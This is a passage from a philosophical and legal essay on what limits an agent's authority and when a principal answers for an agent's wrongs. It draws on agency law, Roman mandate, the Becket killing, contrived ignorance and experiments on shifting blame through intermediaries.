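At least four things might set the limits of a grant of authority: what the principal actually wishes, what the agent may reasonably infer, a custom they share, or moral rules that hold whatever anyone wishes. All four give the same result for the woman and her brother, so we need cases where their results differ.

Carl owns a café and asks his manager to win back the customers he has lost to a new café across the road. She breaks into the rival's kitchen at night and floods it. Carl would secretly have welcomed this, but he has never said or hinted so, and she has no idea he feels that way.

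Ines asks a piano dealer named Frank to buy her a second-hand piano. Dealers in Frank's trade invent faults in an instrument to bring the price down, and expect one another to do the same. Frank does this to a family who know nothing about pianos, and they believe him. Ines has never heard of the practice and would be appalled.

| What fixes the limit | Flooding the kitchen | Inventing faults in the piano |
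|---|---|---|
| The principal's actual wishes | Allowed, since Carl would welcome it | Excluded, since Ines would be appalled |
| What the agent may reasonably infer | Excluded, since Carl gave no sign of wanting it | Probably excluded, since Frank knows that Ines is an outsider |
| Shared custom | Excluded, since no custom allows it | Unclear, since Ines does not share the dealers' custom |
| Moral limits that hold regardless | Excluded | Excluded, since it deceives the family |

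### What the principal secretly wanted

A principal's wishes don't seem to fix the limit. If they did, Carl's manager would have flooded the kitchen on his behalf, which is hard to believe. Another café owner might have made the same request to the same manager and been horrified by the result. The two owners' dealings with her would have been identical, yet only Carl would be party to a burglary. We can think badly of Carl for his secret hopes, particularly if he enjoys the news the next morning, without saying that the manager was acting for him when she turned on the taps.

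The case of Ines makes it look more attractive to limit an agent's authority by the principal's actual wishes. The authority is hers to give, so it may seem unfair that it could cover something she would hate merely because Frank misread her. Someone who holds this view can still excuse an agent who goes beyond their authority by misreading the principal through no fault of their own.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about consent. A host tells her guest to help himself to anything in the fridge, and he eats the cake she made for her daughter's birthday. Nothing about the cake showed that it was reserved. If her intention determines what she consented to, he took the cake without her consent, though innocently. If the evidence available to them determines it, she did consent and can only regret it.

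In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty defends an evidential view. He starts from the idea that people use consent to justify their conduct to each other. The guest can point to what the host said, but not to a thought she kept to herself. Dougherty concludes that consent must be behaviour that expresses the person's will, and that its scope depends on evidence about how to interpret that behaviour.

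Some readers will resist this when the stakes are more intimate. If a patient agrees to "the operation" and a surgeon reasonably but wrongly takes her to mean a more extensive one, it seems cold to tell her that she consented to what was done to her body. It sounds better to say that the surgeon acted without consent but has an excuse. I think this objection has real force for medicine and sex, but less for errands.

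Ines is sending Frank to deal with other people in her name, not exposing her own body to his judgement. She gains from being able to act through someone who cannot read her mind. If her unspoken wishes limited his authority, she could disown actions that everybody present, including Frank, had good reason to think she wanted.

The comparison with consent is limited because the host, in consenting, gives up her own claim to the cake, whereas Ines cannot give up the family's claim to an honest negotiation, however clearly she expresses herself. Dougherty's argument therefore helps interpret what Ines asked Frank to do, but does not settle whether she was entitled to ask for it.

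### What the agent may reasonably infer

American agency law has long used a version of the second answer. Rasmusen (1995), in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation*, quotes the general rule from section 33 of the Second *Restatement* of 1958. An agent may do only what it is "reasonable for him to infer that the principal desires", given what the principal has communicated and the facts the agent knows or should know. Rasmusen adds that the *Restatement* does not bind judges, who follow the decisions of their own state.

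Section 34 of the Second *Restatement* lists circumstances that help to interpret a grant of authority, including the usages of the trade and whether the act is legal. On this approach, a method's illegality is evidence that the principal does not want it. This evidence is usually very strong, but other evidence could outweigh it, which fits Langtry's view that people can cancel an exclusion.

The Third *Restatement* keeps the same approach but spreads it over several sections. Under section 2.01, the agent's reasonable belief about the principal's wishes must accord with the principal's "manifestations to the agent", and section 3.01 applies the same idea to the creation of authority. The agent must therefore both hold the belief and have grounds for it. If Frank realises that Ines would hate his methods, he cannot rely on the possibility that another dealer would have missed this.

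Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, gives priority to "any meaning known by the agent to be ascribed by the principal". How a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal matters only if the agent knows of no such meaning. If a collector always says "something cheap" to mean anything under £5,000, an agent who knows this may spend £4,000, even if a stranger would think that far too much.

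If Carl's manager overhears him telling his brother that he wishes somebody would flood the place, she has a true and well-founded belief about his wishes. But she still seems to lack authority under the American Law Institute's definition, because he did not express the wish to her and it is not what he meant when he asked her to win back customers. This result is sensible, because people often voice wishes to their brothers that they would never ask an employee to carry out.

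When an instruction really is unclear, the principal bears much of the risk. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, an agent who acts reasonably on an ambiguous or broad instruction owes the principal no damages if the principal later repudiates what the agent did. An employee who buys a first-class ticket after hearing only "get there rested" should not have to repay the difference. This rule is fair enough here, because the principal could easily have been more precise and only the principal's money is at stake. It would be a poor reason to let an agent resolve a doubt in favour of a method that hurts somebody else.

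The law also expects agents to interpret their instructions loyally. Deborah DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, treats the agent's fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit as the benchmark for interpreting the principal's instructions. Suppose a widow tells her nephew to spend up to £500 on funeral flowers, and he spends all of it on wilting lilies from his girlfriend's shop. He has kept to her words, but a loyal agent would not have understood them to permit this purchase.

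DeMott also notes that an agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions. The American Law Institute states this duty in section 8.09, alongside a separate duty to stay within the authority granted. Because the duty covers only lawful instructions, an agent who refuses an order to commit a crime does not breach it. This limit does not determine who answers for the crime if the agent obeys.

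### Customs the principal does not share

Trade custom often supplies terms that the parties leave unstated. An agent for a commodities investor may have to follow the rules of the exchange, and DeMott explains that contracts between investors and their brokers may incorporate those rules without mentioning them. Chest of Books' *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other* states that an agent employed in a particular trade may bind the principal by following that trade's usages. Someone who hires a specialist usually wants the job done as specialists do it, so a reasonable agent would often infer that they should follow custom anyway.

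DeMott writes that if agents in some industry customarily deal on their own account with the people they represent, a principal who does not know about the custom has not consented to it merely by hiring one of them. Her example concerns disloyalty to the principal, whereas Frank's lie was meant to save Ines money. But the same reasoning seems to apply if Frank argues that Ines accepted a dealer's methods by hiring a piano dealer. A custom shows what a principal has accepted only if she knows about it or if it is something she would expect to leave to the specialist. Ines would expect Frank to know which makers to avoid and how to test the soundboard, but not to have special rules about lying.

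The officious bystander test leads to the same result. In *Spring v National Amalgamated Stevedores and Dockers Society* (1956), a union argued that a docker's membership contract included an implied term allowing it to comply with the Bridlington Agreement, an arrangement between unions about recruiting each other's members. The judge refused to imply the term because he thought the docker would have replied "What's that?" if a bystander had asked him about including the agreement. Ines would have replied the same way if asked about the dealers' custom.

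Frank was also in a better position to prevent the misunderstanding. Rasmusen argues that when an agent makes a contract the principal did not want, the loss should tend to fall on whoever could have avoided the mistake most easily. He compares the principal with the outsider who dealt with the agent and leaves the agent's liability aside. But the same reasoning suggests that an agent with unusual customs should mention them. Frank could have asked Ines one question, whereas she would have had to learn about the piano trade to know what to forbid.

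If Ines were a dealer herself, she would know what Frank was likely to do, and he would know that she knew, so he might reasonably take her silence to mean that she had no objection. The family would be deceived either way. Custom can therefore help to show what a principal has asked for, but we should not expect it to protect outsiders when everyone in a trade accepts a bad practice.

### Acts against the principal's own interests

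Until recently, lawyers disputed whether a grant of authority could ever cover cheating the principal, as Rachel Leow explains in *Attribution and Agency*. In *Hambro v Burnand* (1904), the English Court of Appeal held that a contract within an agent's written authority bound the principals even if the agent had made it for improper motives. But in *Midland Bank v Reckitt* (1933), a solicitor had a power of attorney to draw cheques on a client's account "without restriction", and used the money to pay his own firm's debts. Lord Atkin held that the solicitor's only actual authority was "to draw cheques for the principal's purposes".

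The legal scholar Sarah Worthington has defended a distinction between lacking authority and abusing it. On her view, an agent has authority if the words of the grant cover what the agent did, and an agent who acts dishonestly abuses that authority. Peter Watts replies that authority rests on consent, and that no principal can be taken to have consented to an agent deliberately acting against the principal's interests.

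Leow tests the two views on an agent who dishonestly makes a terrible contract with an outsider who knows about the dishonesty. On Watts's view, the agent had no actual authority and the outsider could not reasonably have believed otherwise, so the contract does not bind the principal. On Worthington's view, it binds the principal until the principal has it set aside. Leow finds Worthington's result unappealing, and the UK Supreme Court has since sided with Watts in *Philipp*, where Lord Leggatt thought it inconceivable that any sane person would authorise an agent to defraud them.

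Leow agrees with the result but doubts that consent explains it, because the same limit applies to people who act for others without their consent. A carer who makes decisions under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 for someone unable to make them has to act in that person's interests, even though the person never consented. Leow therefore traces the limit to the nature of acting for someone else. Agents have to use their powers for proper purposes, which here means doing what they honestly believe to be in the principal's interests.

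Leow's explanation resembles the fourth answer, since the limit comes from the role and not from a guess about what this principal would have wanted. But neither her explanation nor the Supreme Court's rule relieves the woman whose brother wound back the odometer of responsibility. He got her a better price, and he may honestly have believed that he was serving her interests. The unspoken assumption Lord Leggatt described is that principal and agent will act "honestly in relation to the other", which does not cover honesty toward the buyer.

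Loyalty gives agents some reason to avoid crimes against outsiders, since a police investigation is rarely good for the principal. But this reason weakens as the chance of getting caught falls, and it disappears if the crime is profitable and nobody will ever discover it. Even then, the woman would say, if asked, that she had never wanted her brother to cheat anyone, and most of us would believe her without considering how likely he was to be caught.

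### What agents should assume about principals

The fourth answer explains this most directly. If moral limits hold whatever anyone wishes, fraud is outside every grant of authority, and nobody has to ask what the woman was thinking. But this answer rules out more than Langtry wants, since it would put the flooding outside the manager's authority even if Carl had ordered it in writing. It also explains little about extravagance. Morality doesn't forbid a rich principal to let an agent travel by private jet, yet an agent may not assume that the principal will allow it.

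In the second answer, morality can play a more limited part by affecting what an agent may reasonably infer. Suppose a reliable survey finds that six in ten café owners would secretly like someone to flood a competitor's kitchen. If reasonable inference depends only on probability, Carl's manager could infer that Carl probably wants it done, and Carl's silence would authorise a burglary. So would the silence of the four in ten owners who would be horrified by it.

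An agent should start by assuming that the principal respects other people's rights, even where many principals don't, and should need much better evidence to depart from that assumption than to buy a first-class ticket. One reason is the harm a mistake could do. If the manager wrongly assumes that Carl is law-abiding, he loses some customers he had no right to win back through a crime. If she wrongly assumes that he wants a crime, an innocent person's business suffers and an honest employer may be blamed for it. She can also easily ask him what he wants.

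This would also explain why the exclusions on Langtry's list differ in strength. An agent can learn from a principal's ordinary habits that she likes expensive hotels or doesn't mind rude jokes, but her habits would have to be very different before the agent could reasonably conclude that she wanted somebody hurt. A principal who does want that can still communicate it in some way, but she can't rely on what an agent would ordinarily assume about her.

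## Orders, hints and chosen ignorance that lift the exclusion

Carl could communicate such a wish most plainly by ordering the flooding in writing, which would leave his manager nothing to infer. Langtry says in *The Ethics of Shareholding* that both explicit statements and "nods-and-winks" can cancel a presumed exclusion. Hints cause more trouble in practice. Garcia-Godinez, however, would deny that even the written order authorised the flooding.

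### The boss and the debt

In Langtry's example, a criminal boss authorises a subordinate to collect a debt, and the subordinate can collect it only by using violence. The boss need not mention violence, because the gang's habits have already defeated the normal presumption against it. Langtry says that this is not a moral point but one about the nature of authorisation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

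1. Someone who authorises an end also authorises the only means to it, unless the grant excludes that means.
2. Grants ordinarily exclude violence, but an understanding between principal and agent can remove the exclusion.
3. The boss and his collector understand that violence is acceptable, and nothing else will get the money.
4. So the boss has authorised violence.

If the boss says "break his arm", the argument hardly needs the first two steps.

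Garcia-Godinez reaches the opposite conclusion by a shorter route:

1. To authorise someone is to transfer to them a "normative capacity", a standing to act that moral or legal rules recognise.
2. No such rules give anybody the standing to beat up a debtor.
3. Nobody can transfer a standing they lack.
4. So nobody can authorise a beating.

Garcia-Godinez thinks it is only loose talk to say that a boss who ordered a killing killed "by proxy". In his terms, the boss delegated the job, which means assigning it within a chain of command or forcing someone to do it. He considers the reply that a gang has its own rules, under which the boss can authorise violence. He compares this to a board game in which one player authorises another to buy a country, but neither can claim to own it after the game ends.

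The comparison helps him less than it seems to. No country changes hands in the game, but the debtor's arm is still broken when he leaves the gang's territory, and he will want to know who sent the collector. The gang's rules never gave the collector a right to hit the debtor that anyone else has to respect, but they helped make it true that the collector was working for the boss.

### No mandate for a disgraceful thing

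Roman lawyers had a rule that sounds like Garcia-Godinez's. It concerned mandate, a contract in which one person agreed to do something for another without pay. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Enactments of Justinian. The Digest or Pandects*, the jurist Paulus traces mandate to duty and friendship, which is why it had to be unpaid. Another jurist, Ulpian, states in the same book of the *Digest* (17.1.6.3) that there is no mandate for a disgraceful thing, so nobody can bring an action on mandate over one.

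The second half of Ulpian's sentence explains the rule's effect. Principals used the action on mandate to sue agents who had let them down, and agents used it to recover their expenses. Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook from the same period as the *Digest*, describes a case in which Titius gives you a mandate to steal something or injure someone. If you do it and have to pay a penalty, you cannot recover the money from Titius, because the courts will not settle accounts between the two of you.

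None of this protected Titius from the victim. Elsewhere in the *Digest* (47.10.11.3), Ulpian reports that when someone commits an outrage against another person on my mandate, most jurists hold both of us liable. Ulpian had written that there is no mandate for a disgraceful thing, yet he used the phrase "my mandate" when the victim was suing. The Romans denied that the order created rights between the two wrongdoers, but still held the person who gave it answerable.

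### Conferring a right and answering for the act

This suggests a reply to Garcia-Godinez. Authorising someone normally gives the agent a right or power to act and makes the principal answerable for what the agent does. When the act is a crime, the agent gains no such right or power, but the principal is still answerable. If a thief asks a friend to sell a stolen car, the friend cannot make the buyer its owner, because the thief never owned it. But the friend is still selling it for the thief, and the buyer can fairly complain that the thief cheated him.

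McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, discusses a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord. The philosopher Frances Kamm had argued that the lawyer may act permissibly, with the landlord alone to blame. McMahan replies that the landlord's right not to have the eviction prevented does pass to the lawyer. But if evicting the tenant is wrong, the landlord has no moral permission to do it and so cannot give the lawyer permission. The lawyer then acts wrongly too, though his professional role may excuse him. McMahan does not suggest that the landlord therefore stops being the lawyer's principal.

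The first premise of Garcia-Godinez's argument also has a problem. He draws on Leow's *Understanding Agency* (2019), which defines an agent as someone able to use one or more of the principal's powers. This definition fits sales and contracts well, but not the ordinary means that agents use along the way. When Beryl drives across town with Alice's message, she uses no power of Alice's, since any licensed driver may use the road. If authorising always meant transferring a standing, Alice could not authorise even careful driving. Something else must make Beryl's driving count as done for Alice, and the obvious candidate is that Alice set her to do it. A boss can set a collector to break someone's arm in the same way.

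In *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, Atenasio (2018) defines authorisation as expressing a willingness for someone else to act on one's behalf, in one's name or to further one's aims. He distinguishes two kinds. In permissive authorisation, the authoriser passes authority to others so that they can advance their own interests. In representative authorisation, the authoriser instructs others to advance the authoriser's aims. Atenasio holds that representative authorisation, without an excuse or justification, is enough to make the authoriser responsible for what the other does, but he is unsure about the permissive kind.

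Suppose the boss controls a street and lets an independent burglar work there, asking for nothing in return. The burglar robs number 12 for himself. The boss then sends one of his own men to rob number 14. The boss answers much more directly for the second burglary because his own man went there for him. A difference in the two men's rights cannot explain this, since neither had any right to enter.

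Atenasio compares authorisation to consent, since both are agreements that change people's moral relations to one another. His example is Clytemnestra, who in his version hires Aegisthus to kill her husband, Agamemnon. We blame her for the death, but would not if Aegisthus had acted on his own. The comparison is imperfect, because consent can turn a trespass into a visit, while Clytemnestra's agreement with Aegisthus makes her a party to the wrong that Agamemnon suffers without making it any less wrong.

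### Is the boss only an instigator?

Garcia-Godinez could accept all this and still say that we should blame the boss for causing the violence, not for authorising it. To answer him, we need a case in which someone causes a crime that is not done for them. Blomberg describes one from Saba Bazargan-Forward's book *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability*. A drug dealer who wants a rival out of business points out to an acquaintance how sensible it would be to steal the rival's stock, and the acquaintance steals it. The dealer may well be to blame for the theft, since he meant to bring it about. But the acquaintance stole for himself, and would have ignored the dealer if the dealer had changed his mind and told him to stop.

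Bazargan-Forward explains the difference by a division of labour, in which one person decides and another carries out the decision. According to *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor* (Bazargan-Forward, 2022), a chapter of the same book, promises, agreements and even requests, which nobody has to grant, create this division by giving the person who acts a "protected reason". As Blomberg explains, this is a reason to do as agreed, backed by a second reason to disregard most of the reasons against it. The athlete who hires a thug to injure her rival gives him a protected reason, whereas the dealer only gives advice.

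However, it is doubtful that an agreement to injure someone can give anybody a reason to do it. *Promising to Do Wrong* mentions this as the problem of wicked promises, which is whether promising to steal or kill gives someone any more reason to do so. If not, the thug has no protected reason, and Bazargan-Forward's explanation fails for the crimes it ought to cover. It would fail for much the same reason as Garcia-Godinez's transfer of standing, since in both cases the parties try to create something that morality does not let them create.

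A more modest version avoids the problem by requiring only that the thug treat the athlete's instruction as settling what he will do. He no longer asks whether the rival deserves to be hurt, because he regards that as the athlete's business, and he would go home if the athlete called it off. An agreement can produce this arrangement without giving either of them a good reason for anything.

On this version, the instruction has to make a difference to what the agent does. Bazargan-Forward disagrees, and defends his view with a case that Bernstein quotes in *Reasons and Luck*. A man offers a tiny fee to have a politician killed. The assassin accepts only because she has already agreed to do it for someone who is paying much more, and she promptly forgets the man's offer. Bazargan-Forward holds the man accountable for the murder because his agreement with the assassin was still in force. Bernstein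 objects that this makes people answerable for outcomes they did not help to cause.

Bernstein adds her own case, in which two masterminds separately hire one shooter each to kill a politician. The first shooter hits him, and the second shooter's bullet passes through where he had just been standing. If supplying a purpose were enough to make someone answer for a death, it would be hard to explain why the second mastermind does not answer for this one as the first does.

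Langtry requires the agent to act in virtue of the principal's authority, which gives a better result in both cases. The man with the trifling fee tried to have the politician killed, but the assassin did not act on his authority when she pulled the trigger. The second shooter fired on his employer's behalf, but he killed nobody. Both employers did something terrible, and we can blame them severely for trying without counting the killing as done on their behalf.

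An order can therefore lift an exclusion in the sense that matters to Langtry. The moral limits that hold whatever anyone wishes still apply to the agent, so Carl's manager would wrong the café across the road even if she acted on his written instructions. But those limits do not protect Carl from having to answer for what she does.

### The king's complaint

Few principals put such orders in writing. In December 1170, at his court in Normandy, Henry II of England lost his temper over Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, who had defied him for years. Four knights heard him, crossed the Channel and killed Becket in his cathedral. According to tradition, Henry had asked, "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?" Edward Grim, a clerk whom the knights wounded as he tried to shield Becket, wrote instead that Henry complained of the wretches he had raised in his household, who let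 a low-born clerk treat their lord with contempt.

Henry told no one to do anything in either version. In 1172 he swore at Avranches that he had neither ordered nor wanted the killing, in effect denying that he was its principal. But he accepted that his anger might have prompted it, and he did penance.

McMahan uses the traditional words to challenge Kamm's view. Kamm discusses a story by Bernard Williams in which an army captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a traveller named Jim shoots one. She thinks the offer shifts all the blame for that death to the captain, but that Jim would keep some of it if he had discovered what the captain was willing to do and acted unasked. McMahan imagines a captain who makes no offer but remarks, where Jim can hear him, that he would let the others go if only someone would shoot one. McMahan suspects that any sharp rule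 for sorting such cases would seem arbitrary.

Even if he is right about that, we can still say something about hints. Their grammar matters very little. In Scott's translation of the *Digest*, a principal can give a mandate by saying "I ask", "I wish" or "I direct". A wish is sometimes just a polite instruction, and Henry could not defend himself by saying that he had only asked a question.

The circumstances of a hint matter more than its wording. In June 2017 James Comey, whom President Trump had dismissed as director of the FBI, told a Senate committee that Trump had once sent everyone else out of the room and said he hoped Comey could let go of the investigation of Michael Flynn, his former national security adviser. One senator pointed out that a hope is not an order. Comey answered that he had taken it as a direction, and later said it had reminded him of Henry II's words about Becket.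 Trump denied having said it. If Comey's account is accurate, the fact that Trump cleared the room and was Comey's superior is good evidence that he was expressing more than a wish. The same words from a friend over dinner would only have expressed sympathy for Flynn.

The ways a hearer could act on a remark are also relevant. Becket had already spent six years in exile in France, so there was a well-known way of getting rid of him without killing him. Even if Henry's outburst was a request for somebody to act, the knights could have understood it as a request to arrest Becket or drive him out again, which is very different from a request to kill him.

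### Hints and misreadings

It matters both whether the principal meant a remark as a hint and whether a reasonable agent would take it as one. If Henry meant the knights to kill Becket and they understood this, they killed him on the king's behalf. If Henry was only venting his anger and any sensible person would have realized that, the knights misread him and the murder was their own. If he secretly hoped for a murder but said nothing that conveyed it, he is like Carl in the story where Carl keeps his hopes to himself.

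The remaining case is a principal who doesn't mean to hint but sounds exactly as if he does. On Langtry's account, people can commit themselves to things they do not intend, so a careless king might authorise a murder by accident, though his lack of intention would count in his favour. But this should happen very rarely, because an agent needs very strong evidence before he may conclude that a principal wants somebody hurt. The knights had a long journey ahead, and any of them could have spoken to the king before they left. If they had doubts and did not ask, it was unreasonable of them to think that he wanted Becket dead.

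This creates a difficulty, because hints are useful precisely when asking would not get a straight answer. A subordinate who asks "do you mean you want him killed?" will hear "of course not", whatever the king wants. If a hint always leaves some doubt, and a reasonable agent never acts while in doubt, it might seem that nobody can authorise a crime by hinting, which would give principals a reason to hint instead of giving orders.

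The test of what a reasonable agent would have understood is for cases in which the two parties understood different things. It is a mistake to apply it when the king means his words as a request for a killing and the knights take them that way, because there is no misunderstanding to settle. He cannot complain that they should have checked. The *Restatement*, too, puts the meaning that the agent knows the principal intended first.

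Outsiders seldom know what either person was thinking, so the principal's later conduct is often the best evidence of whether he wanted the act done. A principal who merely spoke carelessly will normally be horrified, help to catch the culprits and say plainly that nobody should do such a thing again. If he promotes them instead, he probably meant them to do it.

### Who bears the risk of ambiguity

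English commercial law also puts much of the risk of an unclear instruction on the principal. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from commission agents in Mauritius, with some leeway in the amount, and they sent about 400. The House of Lords held that he had to accept the shipment because the agents had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of an unclear order. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff added that an agent who can see that an instruction is ambiguous may have to ask what it means.

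Only the principal's money was at stake in the sugar case, as with the first-class train ticket. But when a doubtful instruction concerns harm to someone else, that person had no part in drafting it and cannot ask for clarification. The agent should therefore not treat the doubt as permission, and should bear the risk if he acts on a doubtful hint. If he wrongly guesses that his employer wants a witness frightened, he alone is to blame for that guess.

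But a principal can make it hard to ask. Suppose a manager humiliates anyone who asks her to explain an instruction, and her staff learn to guess what she means. One of them guesses that "sort out the inspector" means a bribe. He should have refused or asked anyway. But the manager cannot use his failure to ask as an excuse, because she taught him not to. She took the risk that somebody would guess this, and may deserve blame even if the bribe would have shocked her.

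Many disputes of this kind arise from the phrase "whatever it takes". Its most famous use came with an explicit limit, when Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised in July 2012 that "within our mandate" the bank would do whatever it took to preserve the euro. Most people leave out such a limit because they expect their listeners to assume it. When a sales director says that the team must do whatever it takes to win the Leeds contract, she means that they should work late and cut the price, not that they may blackmail the buyer.

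The same words can mean something else on Friday if the team first tell her that they have tried everything legal and that the only idea left is to pay the buyer privately. She says, "Whatever it takes." She knows they have the payment in mind, and they know that she knows. If she wanted to rule it out, she needed to do so then, so her answer amounts to an order.

### A ban that nobody means

A principal may also forbid a method while making clear that the agent should use it. Atenasio imagines a husband who leaves a pile of money on a hitman's kitchen table. The husband says it would be great if the hitman killed his wife, but that he is not asking him to do it on his behalf. He calls the money a gift, though he would like it back if she survives.

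Atenasio faces a dilemma in this case. If an express refusal of authority always overrides a tacit grant, criminals can escape responsibility by reciting a formula, but the opposite rule would take away people's control over what they authorise. He concludes that the tacit grant prevails when someone uses the refusal disingenuously, to avoid the ordinary moral consequences of the agreement. The husband has therefore authorised the killing, and no court would find otherwise.

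The conclusion is surely right, but disingenuousness alone cannot be the test. A manager might write "never pay bribes" in the staff handbook purely to protect herself, while her newest employee takes it at face value. If he later pays a bribe because he is desperate to make a sale, he disobeys the rule, since her private insincerity did not give him permission to ignore it. The ban loses its force only if the agent also understands that the principal does not mean it, as the hitman does. Langtry seems to have something like this in mind when he says that only living provisos count, not "dead letters".

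The husband's arrangement reveals his real intent because the hitman has to return the money if he respects the ban. When a principal rewards an agent for a result that both know the agent can reach only by breaking a rule, the agent can learn very little from the rule about what the principal wants. An employer who forbids drivers to speed but pays them only for deliveries that nobody could make within the speed limit is in a similar position, if he knows the distances.

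This also suggests how a principal with a bad reputation can forbid something and be believed. If the gang's boss says "don't hurt him", the collector may think the boss is joking. He is more likely to believe it if the boss adds that he would rather lose the money. An exclusion is convincing when the principal shows that she will accept failure. She must be ready to do so if her agent's authority lapses whenever only an excluded method will work. A long history of ignored rules makes it harder to convince the agent, and in a large firm that history may do more to lift an exclusion than anything a manager says.

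### Arranging not to know

Some principals give no order or hint, but deliberately avoid learning what methods their agent uses. A property developer tells her fixer to get the tenants out of a building by June and adds, "Don't tell me how." He cuts off their heating and sends men round at night. When the newspapers report this, she can truthfully say she knew nothing about it.

Not wanting details is usually innocent. A householder may tell a plumber to fix the boiler and skip the explanation, and nobody would take this as permission to steal the parts. An explanation would only take up the householder's time, but it would leave the developer unable to deny that she knew, and the fixer can work this out. So when she says "Don't tell me how", he can take it as a hint that she expects the methods to be bad and will put up with them.

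In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), the legal philosopher David Luban discusses people like the developer, such as lawyers who avoid asking their clients awkward questions and superiors whose subordinates know what not to tell them. He distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox has already decided to go ahead with something wrong and arranges to be ignorant so that he can deny it later. An ostrich avoids learning the truth because she doesn't want to face the decision it would force on her. If she knew, she might or might not stop, and perhaps even she doesn't know which.

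The fox deserves no credit for his ignorance, because it is part of his plan. The ostrich is harder to judge. A developer who would have dismissed the fixer on learning about the heating is a better person than one who would not have cared. But the tenants still spent the winter without heating, and she chose not to find out, though she easily could have, because she suspected what she would hear.

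If the developer's words lifted the exclusion, her ignorance does not affect whether the fixer acted on her behalf. Langtry does allow that a crime may count less heavily against a principal who did not intend her agent to commit any crime. The developer will say that she intended none, but she has no definite intention about the methods only because she made sure that nobody described them to her. Garcia-Godinez holds that ignorance excuses a principal only when it is justified or at least not culpable, and the same condition should apply to Langtry's allowance.

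Sometimes the agent arranges the principal's ignorance. In 1987 John Poindexter, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, testified to Congress about the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials had used profits from secret arms sales to Iran to support rebels in Nicaragua. Poindexter said he had deliberately not told Reagan about this, so that the president could deny it if it came out. He also said he thought Reagan would have approved, but the White House said Reagan would not have.

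If Poindexter decided this alone, Reagan did not choose to be ignorant, and Poindexter's belief about what Reagan would have approved could not by itself give him authority. The conclusion would be different if Reagan had let his staff know that he wanted this kind of protection. A principal who thanks an aide for keeping unpleasant facts from her gives the aide reason to think she wants the same done next time.

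In other cases the agent never learns that the principal is avoiding the truth. Suppose the developer gives the fixer proper instructions but privately tells her assistant to throw away any letters from tenants. The fixer knows nothing about the letters, so her order does not lift the exclusion, and if he threatens the tenants, he does not do so on her behalf. She may still be to blame for ignoring a danger she had reason to suspect, but that is a failure of care and has little to do with what she authorised.

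### How people blame those who use intermediaries

Several experiments suggest that people can gain by acting through others. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), the economists John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, who has no say. Some deciders divided $10 themselves in each round. Others hired agents, who competed for their business, to divide it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

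Players in this experiment could get agents to share little without telling them to, by staying with stingy agents and leaving generous ones. The agents could see which behaviour kept players with them, so choosing an agent can have much the same effect as a hint. The game also shows how people can together produce a selfish result when few of them would have been so selfish in person.

Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher looked at blame more directly in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In each group of four players, one could choose between a fair division, which gave everyone five points, and an unfair one, which gave the chooser and a second player nine points each and the other two one each. The chooser could also leave the decision to the second player. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair division could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

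The losers mostly punished whichever player chose the unfair division. When the first player delegated the choice and the second chose unfairly, they punished the first much less. Players also delegated more often when punishment was possible, so it seems that at least some of them delegated to shift the blame.

Punishing the second player more could be reasonable, since that player could have chosen the fair division and the first might sincerely have hoped for it. Later experiments removed this explanation. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman tested intermediaries who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, so anyone who delegated made a fair result impossible. People still punished the delegating player less than one who chose unfairly in person, and they punished the powerless intermediary more. Lucas Coffman similarly found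 in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) that third parties punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer one when an intermediary came between them, even a completely passive one.

The psychologist Neeru Paharia and her colleagues used stories instead of games in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009). In one story, a large drug company makes hardly any profit on a cancer drug that it sells for $3 a pill. Some participants read that the company raised the price to $9. Others read that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Participants who read only one version judged the company more harshly when it raised the price than when it sold the rights, although the sale left patients paying more. When participants saw both versions, they judged the sale to be worse.

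The reversal is a reason to distrust the first reaction, because the facts about the company were the same in both conditions. Participants who could compare the cases noticed that the patients were worse off after the sale, while those who saw only the sale seem to have been distracted by the smaller company. Newspaper readers usually see only one case too. They learn what the fixer did to the tenants, but have no story about the developer turning off the heating herself to compare it with.

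These experiments tell us how people assign blame, and so what a calculating principal can expect to gain from an intermediary. They do not tell us who deserves it. They are also some distance from the cases that concern Langtry. The players broke no law and no rule of the game by keeping the money, and the drug company sold its rights without appointing anybody to act for it. (Researchers have since run related experiments in which an AI system takes the intermediary's place.)

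McMahan makes a related point about Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Some subjects were reluctant to give what they believed were harmful electric shocks, but continued when the experimenter said he would be responsible. McMahan suspects an element of bad faith in this, and asks why the subjects should have accepted the experimenter's word. A scientist running an experiment has no special expertise about where moral responsibility lies, and neither does a principal who tells an agent, "This is on you."

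## Emergencies that change what the agent may do

Langtry lists "an emergency" among the things that can cancel a presumed exclusion. A principal who lifts an exclusion with a hint has communicated something, but in an emergency she may not know that anything has happened. *The Ethics of Shareholding* gives no argument for letting an emergency cancel an exclusion, although the reasons for having exclusions suggest one.

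### Why an emergency can lift an exclusion

An agent should normally assume that her principal respects other people's rights. Such a principal would not want a driver to endanger pedestrians so that a pair of curtains arrives by noon. If the parcel contains medicine and someone may die without it, the same principal would probably want the driver to go somewhat faster on an empty road. The same assumption about the principal then counts in favour of speeding, and the agent may reasonably act on it if there is no time to ask.

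The failure of an errand is not in itself an emergency. On Langtry's rules, an agent's authority lapses when only an excluded means will achieve the end. If failure alone were an emergency, the exclusion would stop applying whenever it prevented success, and authority would never lapse. The emergency must therefore threaten something that a decent principal would consider more important than the exclusion, even if she did not care about the errand.

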